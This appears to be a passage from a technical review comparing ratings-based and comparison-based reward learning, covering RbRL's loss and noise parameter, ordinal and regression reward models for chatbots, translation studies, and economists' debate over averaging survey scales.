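RbRL also satisfies stochastic monotonicity. For any cut between classes, the odds of a class above the cut against a class below it are a product of the neighbouring odds given earlier, each of which rises with $x$ (or stays level, if classes are empty). Since this is true for every such pair, the total probability above the cut never falls as $x$ rises. When the slopes are all positive, RbRL also meets the strictest of Tutz's three definitions of an ordinal model, which concerns pairs of classes.

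Strictly, though, RbRL does not describe a noisy value crossing boundaries. According to *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (2014), adjacent-category models have no interpretation in terms of latent variables. RbRL's rater is closer to someone who judges how well each class fits the clip, with separate noise in each judgement, and picks the best fit. The difference may not matter much in practice. Cumulative and adjacent-category models typically fit data about equally well, according to *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020). With only two classes, the two models are identical if the noise is logistic.

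### Does the loss ignore the order of the classes?

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* objects that RbRL's cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the classes, so a rating of 3 counts as no closer to 4 than to 1.

That is true of an ordinary classifier, which has a separate output for each class and can make any of them likely or unlikely. RbRL can adjust only one number for each clip, the predicted return, and all the class probabilities depend on it. The table shows the loss at different predicted returns for a clip that the rater put in the lowest class. It assumes five equally wide classes and $k = 30$, the values that White and colleagues use to illustrate their formula. For comparison, the last column gives the loss in a cumulative model with the same boundary at 0.2 and the same steepness there.

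| Predicted return | Class it falls in | RbRL loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.28 | 3.63 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 11.28 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 19.47 | 8.40 |

Missing by four classes costs RbRL more than eleven times as much as missing by one. So the criticism is wrong about RbRL. If anything, the problem may be the opposite one. RbRL's loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, whereas the cumulative loss grows in proportion to it. A rater who accidentally labels an excellent clip "very bad" will therefore distort RbRL's reward model more than a cumulative one. (The regression term that *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* adds might still help, for some other reason.)

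### Does the loss pull every class to its midpoint?

White and colleagues write that a class is most probable when the predicted return is in the middle of that class's range. Kharyal and colleagues' criticism that RbRL pulls clips towards the midpoints depends on this claim.

For the lowest and highest classes this is wrong. With the same five classes and $k = 30$, the probability of the lowest class is 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1, but 0.92 at 0. The parabola in the numerator does peak at the midpoint, but the denominator changes too. Write $m_i$ for the midpoint of class $i$, and $\bar m(x)$ for the average of all the midpoints, weighted by the class probabilities at $x$. Then

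$$\frac{d}{dx}\log Q_i(x) = 2k\,\big(m_i - \bar m(x)\big)$$

The lowest midpoint is always below the average, so the probability of the lowest class falls across the whole range from 0 to 1. Training therefore pushes clips with the lowest label towards 0 and, by the same argument, clips with the highest label towards 1. Kharyal and colleagues give a matching derivative in their appendix, but they wrongly conclude that it is zero at the midpoint, which would require the contributions of the other classes to cancel.

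In the middle classes they nearly cancel when $k$ is large. At $k = 30$, the best predicted return for class 1 is about 0.298, just below its midpoint of 0.3. At $k = 1$, however, training pushes the predicted return for class 1 down to 0 as well, and the one for class 3 up to 1. Only class 2 keeps its optimum at the midpoint.

Some of the criticism still holds after this correction. RbRL still has a single preferred return for each label, and a flexible reward model will tend to give all the "very good" clips similar returns near the top of the range. That could be a problem late in training, when most of the useful distinctions are between good clips.

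But the crowding comes from treating each label as correct. Suppose a clip's true position is 0.1 and its rater is as noisy as the formula implies, giving it a 0 about 76% of the time and a 1 about 23% of the time. The average loss over these labels is lowest at exactly 0.1, because the 1s pull the clip up just enough to balance the 0s. One label per clip can have a similar effect if the dataset contains many similar clips, because the reward model has to give them similar returns.

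This also affects how much weight to give Proposition 1, which states that the true reward function need not minimise RbRL's loss. The proposition is correct, but it assumes noise-free labels, whereas RbRL's formula treats labels as noisy. If the noise has the form that the formula assumes, and $k$ and the boundaries are correct, the true returns do minimise the expected loss. R4 and RbRL are therefore each correct under their own assumption about the rater.

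### Choosing the noise parameter

In most ordinal regressions, nobody has to choose the amount of noise, because the model can make its predictions sharper by scaling them up. RbRL prevents this by restricting predicted returns to between 0 and 1, so the choice of the noise parameter $k$ matters.

In the earlier example, clips A, B, C and D have returns of 20, 40, 55 and 70. Suppose the rater puts A and B in the lower of two classes and C and D in the higher. If the reward model predicts these returns correctly, they become 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 after rescaling, and the boundary is halfway between B and C, at 0.55. With $k = 30$, the predicted chance of a high label is 1% for B and 99% for C. With $k = 1$, it is only 61% even for D, the best clip, leaving a 39% chance that the rater puts D in the lower class.

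A value near 1 is nevertheless what Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend. They trained simulated walking and running robots on ratings from a program and tried five values of $k$, with two and with six classes. These are the mean rewards per episode:

| $k$ | Walker, 2 classes | Walker, 6 | Quadruped, 2 | Quadruped, 6 | Cheetah, 2 | Cheetah, 6 |
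|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 889 | 915 | 133 | 228 | 444 | 403 |
| 0.5 | 891 | 916 | 178 | 370 | 372 | 453 |
| 1 | 923 | 931 | 149 | 478 | 481 | 413 |
| 5 | 873 | 914 | 248 | 474 | 455 | 324 |
| 10 | 839 | 912 | 197 | 381 | 427 | 420 |

Setting $k$ to 1 gives the best average in four of the six columns, although many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs (the Quadruped average of 478 has a spread of 138). Such a low value is odd because the simulated rater never makes a mistake, so describing it accurately would require a very large $k$. The parameter therefore seems to serve less to estimate the rater's noise than to keep training stable, perhaps by stopping the reward model from fitting every label too closely. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* sets $k$ to 30, which implies a much less noisy rater.

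Rose and colleagues also tried replacing the exponent with $-k(x - m_i)^2$, a direct measure of distance from the midpoint. The squared term cancels here too. When the classes are equally wide, the new formula gives exactly the same probabilities as the old one. When they are not, neighbouring classes are no longer equally likely at the boundary between them. With two classes and a boundary at 0.8, for instance, the higher class becomes the more likely one from 0.65 upwards, so clips between 0.65 and 0.8 get the wrong prediction. (Rose and colleagues found the new formula more stable overall when they varied the simulated rater's boundaries.)

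### RbRL's experiments

White and colleagues first compared RbRL with learning from comparisons on two simulated tasks, Walker and Quadruped. The rater was a program with evenly spaced class boundaries. They used 1,000 queries for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped, with ten runs for each condition.

On Walker, more classes led to better policies, and RbRL with five or six classes beat comparisons. But on Quadruped, RbRL beat comparisons with only two or three classes and got worse with more. White and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced boundaries were a bad choice for that task. Rose and colleagues suggest another cause, that the extra classes at the top have hardly any clips in them because RbRL collects most of its ratings early in training, when nearly all the clips are poor.

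These results are hard to reconcile with R4's experiments, where RbRL scored 77 on walker-walk and 111 on cheetah-run. When Rose and colleagues varied $k$, RbRL's average score never fell below 839 on Walker or 324 on Cheetah. The two groups used different reinforcement learning algorithms and schedules for collecting ratings, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, RbRL can evidently score much higher than the R4 comparison suggests. It is also sensitive to ordinary engineering choices. Rose and colleagues report that changing the network's activation function, the function each unit applies to its input, raised one Cheetah score from 130 to almost 300.

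To find out how many classes a person can handle, one of the paper's authors rated Cheetah clips on scales of 2 to 8 classes, with three training runs per scale. Policies were better with 3 to 7 classes than with 2 or 8. White and colleagues think that two classes convey too little and that it's hard to give each of eight classes a clear meaning. That's plausible, but one expert rater and three runs per scale can't establish where the limit is, and R4's volunteers used as many as 12 classes.

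The main human study had 20 participants without expertise in the tasks. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven on Swimmer, and six on teaching Hopper to do a backflip. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order with a break in between. The clips lasted one or two seconds.

Ratings produced policies that were, on average across participants, about as good as those from comparisons or better. White and colleagues also report a clearer advantage for ratings among the top three participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were picked afterwards. The backflip task had no reward function to measure against, so the researchers themselves judged videos of the best policies and preferred the one from ratings.

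Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. This faster labeling is the best-known argument for ratings. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. In questionnaires, they described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

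The study used only two rating classes, so there is a single boundary. A rating then carries at most one bit, as a comparison does, and RbRL reduces to logistic regression on the predicted return. The results therefore support asking people about one clip at a time, but they are not evidence about scales with several ordered classes. The paper's human evidence on those scales comes from the single expert rater.

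White and colleagues also mention that attention and fatigue could make ratings inconsistent over a session. No value of $k$ can represent a standard that gradually shifts in this way, because $k$ describes noise equally likely to push a rating up or down at any moment.

### Graded comparisons of chatbot responses

Developers of language models have also started to use ordered labels, mostly to train the reward models that score a chatbot's responses. Usually an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and says how much better one is, instead of rating a single response.

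A grade such as "slightly better" depends on the gap between two hidden values, so an annotator's general harshness cancels out. Someone who would rate both responses "bad" can still call the first one slightly better. The size of the gap that counts as "slightly" can vary, however. If an annotator's line between "slightly better" and "better" shifts, the grade changes but the winner stays the same, whereas a shift in the boundary between two rating classes can reverse the apparent order of two clips.

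Afsharrad and colleagues apply the cumulative model to these grades. They compare the difference between the two responses' rewards with a series of thresholds, which they train together with the reward model. Their datasets have seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", so the model needs six thresholds. The most successful version makes the thresholds symmetric around zero, so that "much better" and "much worse" cover reward differences of the same size in opposite directions.

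They also prove that if a model gets every training example right, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so training could inflate them without limit. RbRL avoids this by rescaling returns, while Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds.

The alternatives are rules of thumb that build hand-picked numbers into the usual loss for comparisons, such as a required margin of 3 points for "significantly better" and 2 for "better". Across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the symmetric ordinal method beat all three rules of thumb in 7 of 12 cases. Averaged over the six trained models on each benchmark, it beat the best rule by a modest margin, about 1.7 percentage points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench.

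The ordinal method is better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out examples, it predicted 29.7% of grades exactly and 72.5% to within one grade. Models trained with the rules of thumb, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

A more striking claim is that the method makes milder mistakes. It made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard reward model, and the average margin by which it was wrong was 87% smaller. Part of the difference in margin may only reflect the scale of the rewards, so the number of errors is the safer comparison. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, and dividing every reward by 5 would shrink every margin by 80% without changing any ranking.

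### Grades as probabilities

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use no thresholds. They note that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference but merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper instead converts each grade to a probability and trains the reward model to predict it. "Slightly better" becomes 0.75, meaning that 75% of the population would prefer the first response, and "same" becomes 0.5.

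This works if the grades are right on average. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response and annotators can answer only 0, 0.5 or 1. If 40% of them answer 0.5 and 60% answer 1, the average is 0.8, which is correct. Liu and colleagues prove that when grades are right on average, a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise is never higher with finer grades than with better-or-worse labels.

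In the experiments, a small Llama model trained on two-way labels chose the better response 76.7% of the time on an unfamiliar benchmark, compared with 80.2% when trained on three grades and 81.0% on five. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five grades. Most of the improvement came from adding the option of a tie.

However, Liu and colleagues generated the labels in this experiment from a larger reward model and designed them to be right on average. The experiment shows how much finer grades help when that assumption holds. People's grades may not satisfy it, because an annotator who says "slightly better" has probably not estimated what 75% of the population would think. Liu and colleagues propose putting that definition of "slightly better" in the instructions.

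One objection to threshold models is that someone has to tune the extra parameters. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by learning the thresholds from the data. They also tested a version of the probability approach with hand-picked values between 0.65 and 0.95. On average, it did worse than their own method on both benchmarks. This is a fair test of arbitrary values, but it doesn't show how the approach would do with grades that annotators gave with the probabilities in mind.

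### Ratings of single responses

Ratings of single responses are closer to RbRL's ratings of single clips. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating a response might receive, but it learns these probabilities mainly from comparisons. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1 percentage point. The labels are meant to give the scores an absolute meaning, which accuracy at picking the better response would not measure.

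WildReward, by Peng and colleagues, learns directly from single responses in conversations between users and chatbots. A language model sorted each user's next message into levels of satisfaction. Dropping the unclear cases left about 186,000 responses in four ordered classes, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model predicts whether a response lies above each of the three boundaries between classes, which doesn't require assuming that the classes are equally far apart.

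The larger, 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional reward model tested. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge content regardless of style and length, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. So ordered labels of single responses can train a competitive reward model even when nobody intended the labels as ratings.

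The same study has an example of an error that a noise model can't handle. Users often react angrily when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, which puts a good response in a low class. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on tests where refusing is right, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where refusing is wrong. An ordered-response model is built on the assumption that errors go in both directions and roughly cancel over many labels. These errors all lowered the rating of the same kind of response, so collecting more of them would only have made the model more confident in the wrong answer.

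## The view that ratings can be used as numbers

The simplest way to learn from ratings is to treat each label as a measurement. If a rater gives a clip a 3, the designers train the reward model to predict a return close to 3, and penalise it by the square of the miss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat G(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\right)^2$$

Here $\hat G(\tau_i)$ is the predicted return of clip $\tau_i$ and $c(\tau_i)$ is its label. This is ordinary regression. It needs no class boundaries, and it tolerates the occasional label in the wrong order, which R4's central assumption rules out. In exchange, it assumes that the labels are evenly spaced in hidden return, so that going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4. (Designers can use codes other than 0, 1, 2, but they have to pick some.)

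Part of the appeal is that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1, and the loss reflects this. For a clip rated 4, predicting 3 gives a loss of 1, while predicting 1 gives a loss of 9.

Treating ratings as numbers is also attractive because numbers can be averaged. The mean of the labels a clip would get is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, so independent errors tend to cancel. If a rater's labels for a clip have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of four independent labels has a standard deviation of 0.4.

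When a rater's class boundary varies from one rating to the next, as the lenient rater's did, average ratings can even recover the distances between hidden returns. Suppose a rater has two classes, 0 and 1, and on each rating the boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A clip with a hidden return of 30 gets a 1 30% of the time, and one with a hidden return of 80 gets a 1 80% of the time, so the mean rating is proportional to hidden return. But if the boundary usually falls near 50, a given difference in hidden return changes the mean rating more near the middle of the range than near the ends.

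### Why order is not enough when there is chance

A reward model can put outcomes in the right order and still score the wrong policy higher, as it did with the four clips earlier. Suppose policy P always returns 50, while policy Q returns 10 or 80 with equal chance. P is better, since Q averages 45. If the reward model scores the middle outcome as 40 instead of 50 and the other two correctly, the order is unchanged, but Q's average of 45 is now higher than P's 40. Any score between 10 and 45 for the middle outcome has the same effect.

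R4 doesn't distinguish between the two sets of numbers, but regression isn't guaranteed to be right either. If a rater puts the three outcomes in classes 0, 1 and 2, the two policies tie with an average rating of 1.

Returns are sums of step rewards, which limits how freely they can be relabelled. Suppose 10, 50 and 80 are rewards for single steps, with no discounting. A clip with a 10 followed by an 80 totals 90, and a clip with two 50s totals 100. After the relabelling, the totals are 90 and 80, so the order flips. A correct ranking of these two clips therefore rules out the relabelling. It requires the middle value to be above 45, which is the same condition needed for P to beat Q.

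Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much a learner could infer about rewards from the correct order of every possible stretch of behaviour, of any length. In the best case, that order determines the reward of every step except for the choice of unit. In the worst case, any relabelling of the step rewards that keeps their order and keeps zero at zero is also consistent with it. Which case applies depends on the environment. For example, if every episode ends after one step, no clip can contain two of the rewards, so the order cannot rule out the relabelling of 50 as 40.

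Real data are much less informative than this. The clips are usually about the same length, and a rater may well call both the 90 and the 100 "good". Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting clip lengths to future work. They conclude that even with perfect data, order alone is "insufficient in stochastic environments".

### Trade-offs between prompts

Chatbot developers face a similar problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. One model wins on two of them by polishing the style, and the other wins on one by correcting a dangerous medical error. The first model has more wins, but the second is the better choice.

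They prove that no algorithm can always avoid choosing the wrong model if it sees only which response to each prompt is better. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers who agree about which response to each prompt is better, but disagree about which prompt matters more, would give identical comparisons. Any algorithm must then choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

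This argument applies only partly to ratings, because raters can use the same scale for every prompt. Suppose that correcting the medical error raises one response from 1 to 5, and polishing raises two other responses from 4 to 5. The total gains are 4 and 2, so the model that corrects the error is rightly preferred. But the scale compresses the difference, which is 100 against 0.4 in Whitfill and Slocum's example. If polishing improved five responses instead of two, the wrong model would be preferred, by 5 to 4.

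Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales, arguing that a score of 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times less good than a 5. They also object to inferring how much better one response is from how often people choose it over another. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements look equally large even though the spelling matters much less. This is also a problem for the noisy-boundary view, which relies on the frequency of errors to estimate distances.

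Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, then fitted the model to the results by minimizing squared error. The annotators reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than picking the better response.

In the cleanest test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which whole model they preferred. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on wins alone. The results were less impressive in real chatbot training, where the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark and the one trained on wins won 3.8%. On held-out pairs, both favoured the response that people preferred only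 about 51% of the time. The annotators never paid anything, so the amounts may be less meaningful than real payments.

### An early test with translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested five-point ratings directly against comparisons in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier attempt to improve a shopping site's translations using 148,000 star ratings from users, covering about 70,000 product titles, had failed. Simulated ratings had worked in the same setting, so the researchers suspected that the users' ratings were unreliable.

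The new study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good". Another 14 students compared the pairs and could answer "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice, to measure how consistent each person's judgments were.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the ratings by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

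| | Raw ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one rater, on average | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Between raters, without the least consistent people | – | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | – | 0.324 | 0.352 |

People agreed with themselves somewhat better when comparing, but with so few raters the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.16). Between raters, raw ratings and comparisons came out almost equal. Standardising significantly improved agreement on the ratings, which suggests that some students were simply harsher than others or used less of the scale. There is no equivalent correction for a choice between two translations. (The alphas aren't strictly comparable, since Kreutzer and colleagues computed them on an interval scale for ratings and an ordinal scale for comparisons.)

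Two years later, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) stated the result more strongly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. They wrote that the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge had turned out to be false, citing agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures exclude 8 of the 16 raters in one group and 9 of the 14 in the other. Agreement differed little between the full groups, and the raters found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a ten-point scale of ease and rating 4.8. The paper's other argument, that ratings can show when both translations are bad, is more convincing.

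The researchers then trained reward models, using regression for the standardised ratings and a standard comparison loss for the pairs. They checked the learned rewards against translation error, measured by the number of edits needed to match a human reference translation. A good reward model's rewards should have a strong negative correlation with this error. They then used each reward model to train the translation system and scored the result with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The simulated feedback came from a program that scored translations against the references.

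| Feedback | Correlation with error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | – | 27.0 |
| Human ratings | −0.219 | 28.1 |
| Human comparisons | −0.131 | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings | −0.257 | 28.2 |
| Simulated comparisons | −0.131 | 27.8 |

Ratings did better on both measures, and human ratings were nearly as useful as simulated ones. The translation system scored only 27.5 when trained directly on the logged ratings, without a reward model, so the reward model helped it generalise from a small set of ratings.

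It's less clear that ratings' advantage over comparisons comes from the people giving the feedback. Comparisons gave equally weak correlations when the feedback was simulated, so the problem was probably in the comparison model or its training rather than in the students' judgements. All the correlations are low. Kreutzer and colleagues also drew four out of five batches for training the reward models from a separate set of 90,000 translations with automatic scores, so the models learned only partly from human feedback. The gain of 1.1 points is real but modest, since training on reference translations could add as much as 7 points.

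### Larger tests with chatbots

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Annotators rated the helpfulness of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale, then said which response was better and by how much. After filtering, about 7,000 pairs had both kinds of label. The researchers built every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested each one on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

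| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring how much better | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by how much better | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Regression and comparisons did about equally well, as long as the comparison loss used the strength of the preference. Combining the two did best, and extrapolating the model's weights then brought the accuracy to 94.1%.

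The gain from combining ratings with preferences makes sense because the two kinds of label contain slightly different information. The difference between two ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90), but when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found that converting ratings into comparisons worked relatively poorly in early experiments, although Muslimani and colleagues had some success with this on robot tasks.

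One practical advantage of regression is that a predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so developers can discard every response that scores below 3. The scores from the best comparison model, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, have meaning only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also supports alternatives to the standard comparison loss. On two chatbot datasets, reward models trained as classifiers generally did better than those trained with that loss, though the experiments used a reward model in place of human judgement.

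None of this shows whether ratings are spaced correctly. RewardBench tests only order, so it can't measure the main benefit regression is supposed to have.

### Combining regression with classification

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* adds a regression term to RbRL. The motivation is that people choose a category for a clip but also judge how far it is from some internal standard. The method turns a label $y$ into a target return by adding it up over the steps of the clip and taking a logarithm:

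$$R(\tau) = \log\Big(1 + \alpha \sum_{t} y\Big)$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They chose the logarithm to keep training stable, since most early clips have low ratings. But using it also makes a strong assumption about the spacing between ratings. For a clip of 50 steps, labels of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33, so the step from 0 to 1 is eight times as large as the step from 2 to 3. A policy that always earns a 1 then has an average target of 3.26, while one that earns 0 or 2 with equal chance averages 1.97. With the plain labels, both policies average 1.

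The total loss combines RbRL's cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{CE}}$, with the squared error, $L_{\text{reg}}$:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log\lambda_2$$

Training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ along with the reward model. For a given pair of losses, the best choice is $\lambda_1^2 = L_{\text{CE}}$ and $\lambda_2^2 = L_{\text{reg}}$, so the smaller loss gets more weight. With these values, the method in effect minimises the product of the two losses. Conveniently, the units of the losses then don't matter, but a small loss doesn't always mean that its half of the model is right.

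The researchers tested the method on six simulated control tasks with 2 to 6 rating classes, using 2,000 ratings and ten runs for each setting. It consistently beat plain RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat an agent trained on the task's true reward, though that number varied by task and a designer would have to find it. Using both terms was usually better than using either alone, as was learning the weights rather than setting them equal. In a few settings on the cart-balancing and walking tasks, equal weights or regression alone did slightly better.

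The results show that the extra term helps training. They can't show that people's ratings behave like numbers, or that a logarithm describes them, because all the ratings came from a program with fixed boundaries.

### The dispute over averaging survey answers

Economists have debated the same issue for years, because they routinely average answers to happiness questions. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such averages almost never establish which of two groups is happier, even if everyone has the same class boundaries.

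An example from Bond and Lang's 2014 working paper has two groups, here called X and Y:

| Answer | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Y looks happier than X. If happiness is normally distributed in each group and the two class boundaries are at 0 and 1, the percentages imply a mean of 0.50 for X and 0.60 for Y. Happiness also varies more in Y, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59 in X.

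Happiness has no natural unit, however, so one could equally well replace each person's happiness $h$ with $-e^{-ch}$ for some positive $c$. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the unhappy end of the scale. If a group's original mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, its new mean is

$$-\exp\left(-c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

With $c = 2$, X has a mean of −0.75 and Y has a mean of −0.77, so X now ranks as happier. Y has more very unhappy people because its spread is wider, and the new scale gives them more weight. Whenever the spreads differ, some such transformation, or its mirror image, reverses the ranking.

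Policies are like groups here, with episodes in place of people. P and Q are an extreme case because P has no spread.

Bond and Lang reversed well-known findings in nine areas of happiness research this way. One of these findings, covered in their 2018 empirical appendix, is that Americans have not become happier as national income has grown. A fairly mild transformation ($c$ of about 0.68) makes the relation positive, but a statistically significant positive relation (at the 5% level) requires a much stronger one (2.25) and is therefore harder to believe.

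Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, give a test for when recoding the answers can reverse a result. For two groups, it amounts to comparing the share of answers at or above each class. If the same group leads at every class, no order-preserving recoding can change which group has the higher average. In the example, Y leads by 81% to 80% at "pretty happy" or above and by 28% to 20% at "very happy", so no such recoding can put X ahead. Beyond recoding, Bond and Lang's reversal requires that people who say "not too happy" in Y are, on average, considerably unhappier than those who give the same answer in X.

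P and Q fail the test. P always reaches at least the middle class and Q does so half the time, but Q reaches the top class half the time and P never does. Which policy has the higher average therefore depends on the spacing between the classes. Designers who have ratings of two policies could easily run this check before trusting the averages.

### Do people space their answers evenly?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, replied to sceptics by testing whether numerical ratings predict what people do. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether those people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year.

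In 9 of 12 cases, a single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status, though often by a tiny margin. In Germany, for example, satisfaction explained 9.1% of the variation in moving house, and the other variables explained 8.9%. A more relevant finding is that the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, with some curvature.

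Bond and Lang had already answered part of this in 2014. They pointed out that test scores also predict wages and education, yet everyone accepts that test scores are ordinal. The near-straight line is better evidence than a correlation alone, but it shows equal spacing only if the chance of leaving changes linearly with true satisfaction. Bond and Lang accept that an outside outcome can anchor a scale, but they worry that different outcomes may imply different spacings.

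Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the spacing more directly, with 1,268 people in Britain. They asked some participants to treat a satisfaction scale as evenly spaced and compared their answers with everyone else's. They also had people rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the real measurements. When people used sliders to show how they had spaced the satisfaction scale, 42% indicated even spacing.

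Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised their results with an index that is 0 when the labels are evenly spaced and 1 when a single step between adjacent labels covers the whole scale. Their four estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, though the wider parts of the scale differed between estimates. The logarithmic targets in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* score about 0.63 for four classes and 50-step clips, and Kaiser and Lepinteur consider anything above 0.3 unlikely. If people rate robot clips the way they answer surveys, the plain labels would be a much better guess than the logarithmic targets.

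The researchers then reanalysed more than 80 economics papers. They could reverse the direction of about 20% of the effects by allowing plausible departures from even spacing, and about 60% by allowing any spacing. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust than their directions, and the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could change tenfold under plausible spacings.

That is bad news for reward learning. Choosing between P and Q depends on whether the gap from 10 to 50 is larger than the gap from 50 to 80. In this example the gaps are 40 and 30, and a fairly mild distortion would be enough to reverse them. (Rankings of medians survive any relabelling, but reinforcement learning normally maximises the mean.)

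Asking raters about gambles would be a more direct anchor. A designer could show someone the three outcomes and ask whether they would rather have the middle one for certain or a coin toss between the other two. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people choose by expected return, their choices among all such gambles determine the returns up to a change of unit and zero point, which is what an interval scale requires. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying such choices in future work.

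## The view that only comparisons can be trusted

Choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble is a kind of comparison, and some researchers would ask raters only for comparisons. Their main worry is that people use scales differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote several researchers who hold this view before arguing against it. One group wrote that viewers "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences". Another wrote that a raw 7 out of 10, without other information, is "potentially useless".

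A comparison avoids the problem because one person judges both clips. If a rater's scores are some unknown increasing function of hidden return, the clip with the higher return gets the higher score, so the order of that rater's judgements is reliable even if the numbers are not. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) likewise argue in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, whereas the meaning of a comparison is unambiguous.

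A designer who accepts this view could still collect ratings and use only the order within each person's labels. But that order leaves out comparisons the rater could have made, such as which of two clips in the same class is better.

Another option is to correct each person's scores for harshness, which helped in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study but doesn't always help. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, a chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Estimating a correction requires enough ratings from each person. The correction also usually assumes that raters differ in a simple way, such as by a constant shift, but a rater may be generous at one end of the scale and harsh at the other.

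One person's standards can also change over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) shows near-identical stretches of behaviour that got very different values at different moments in a study where people gave feedback while watching an agent play. Someone comparing two clips side by side at least judges both by the same standard.

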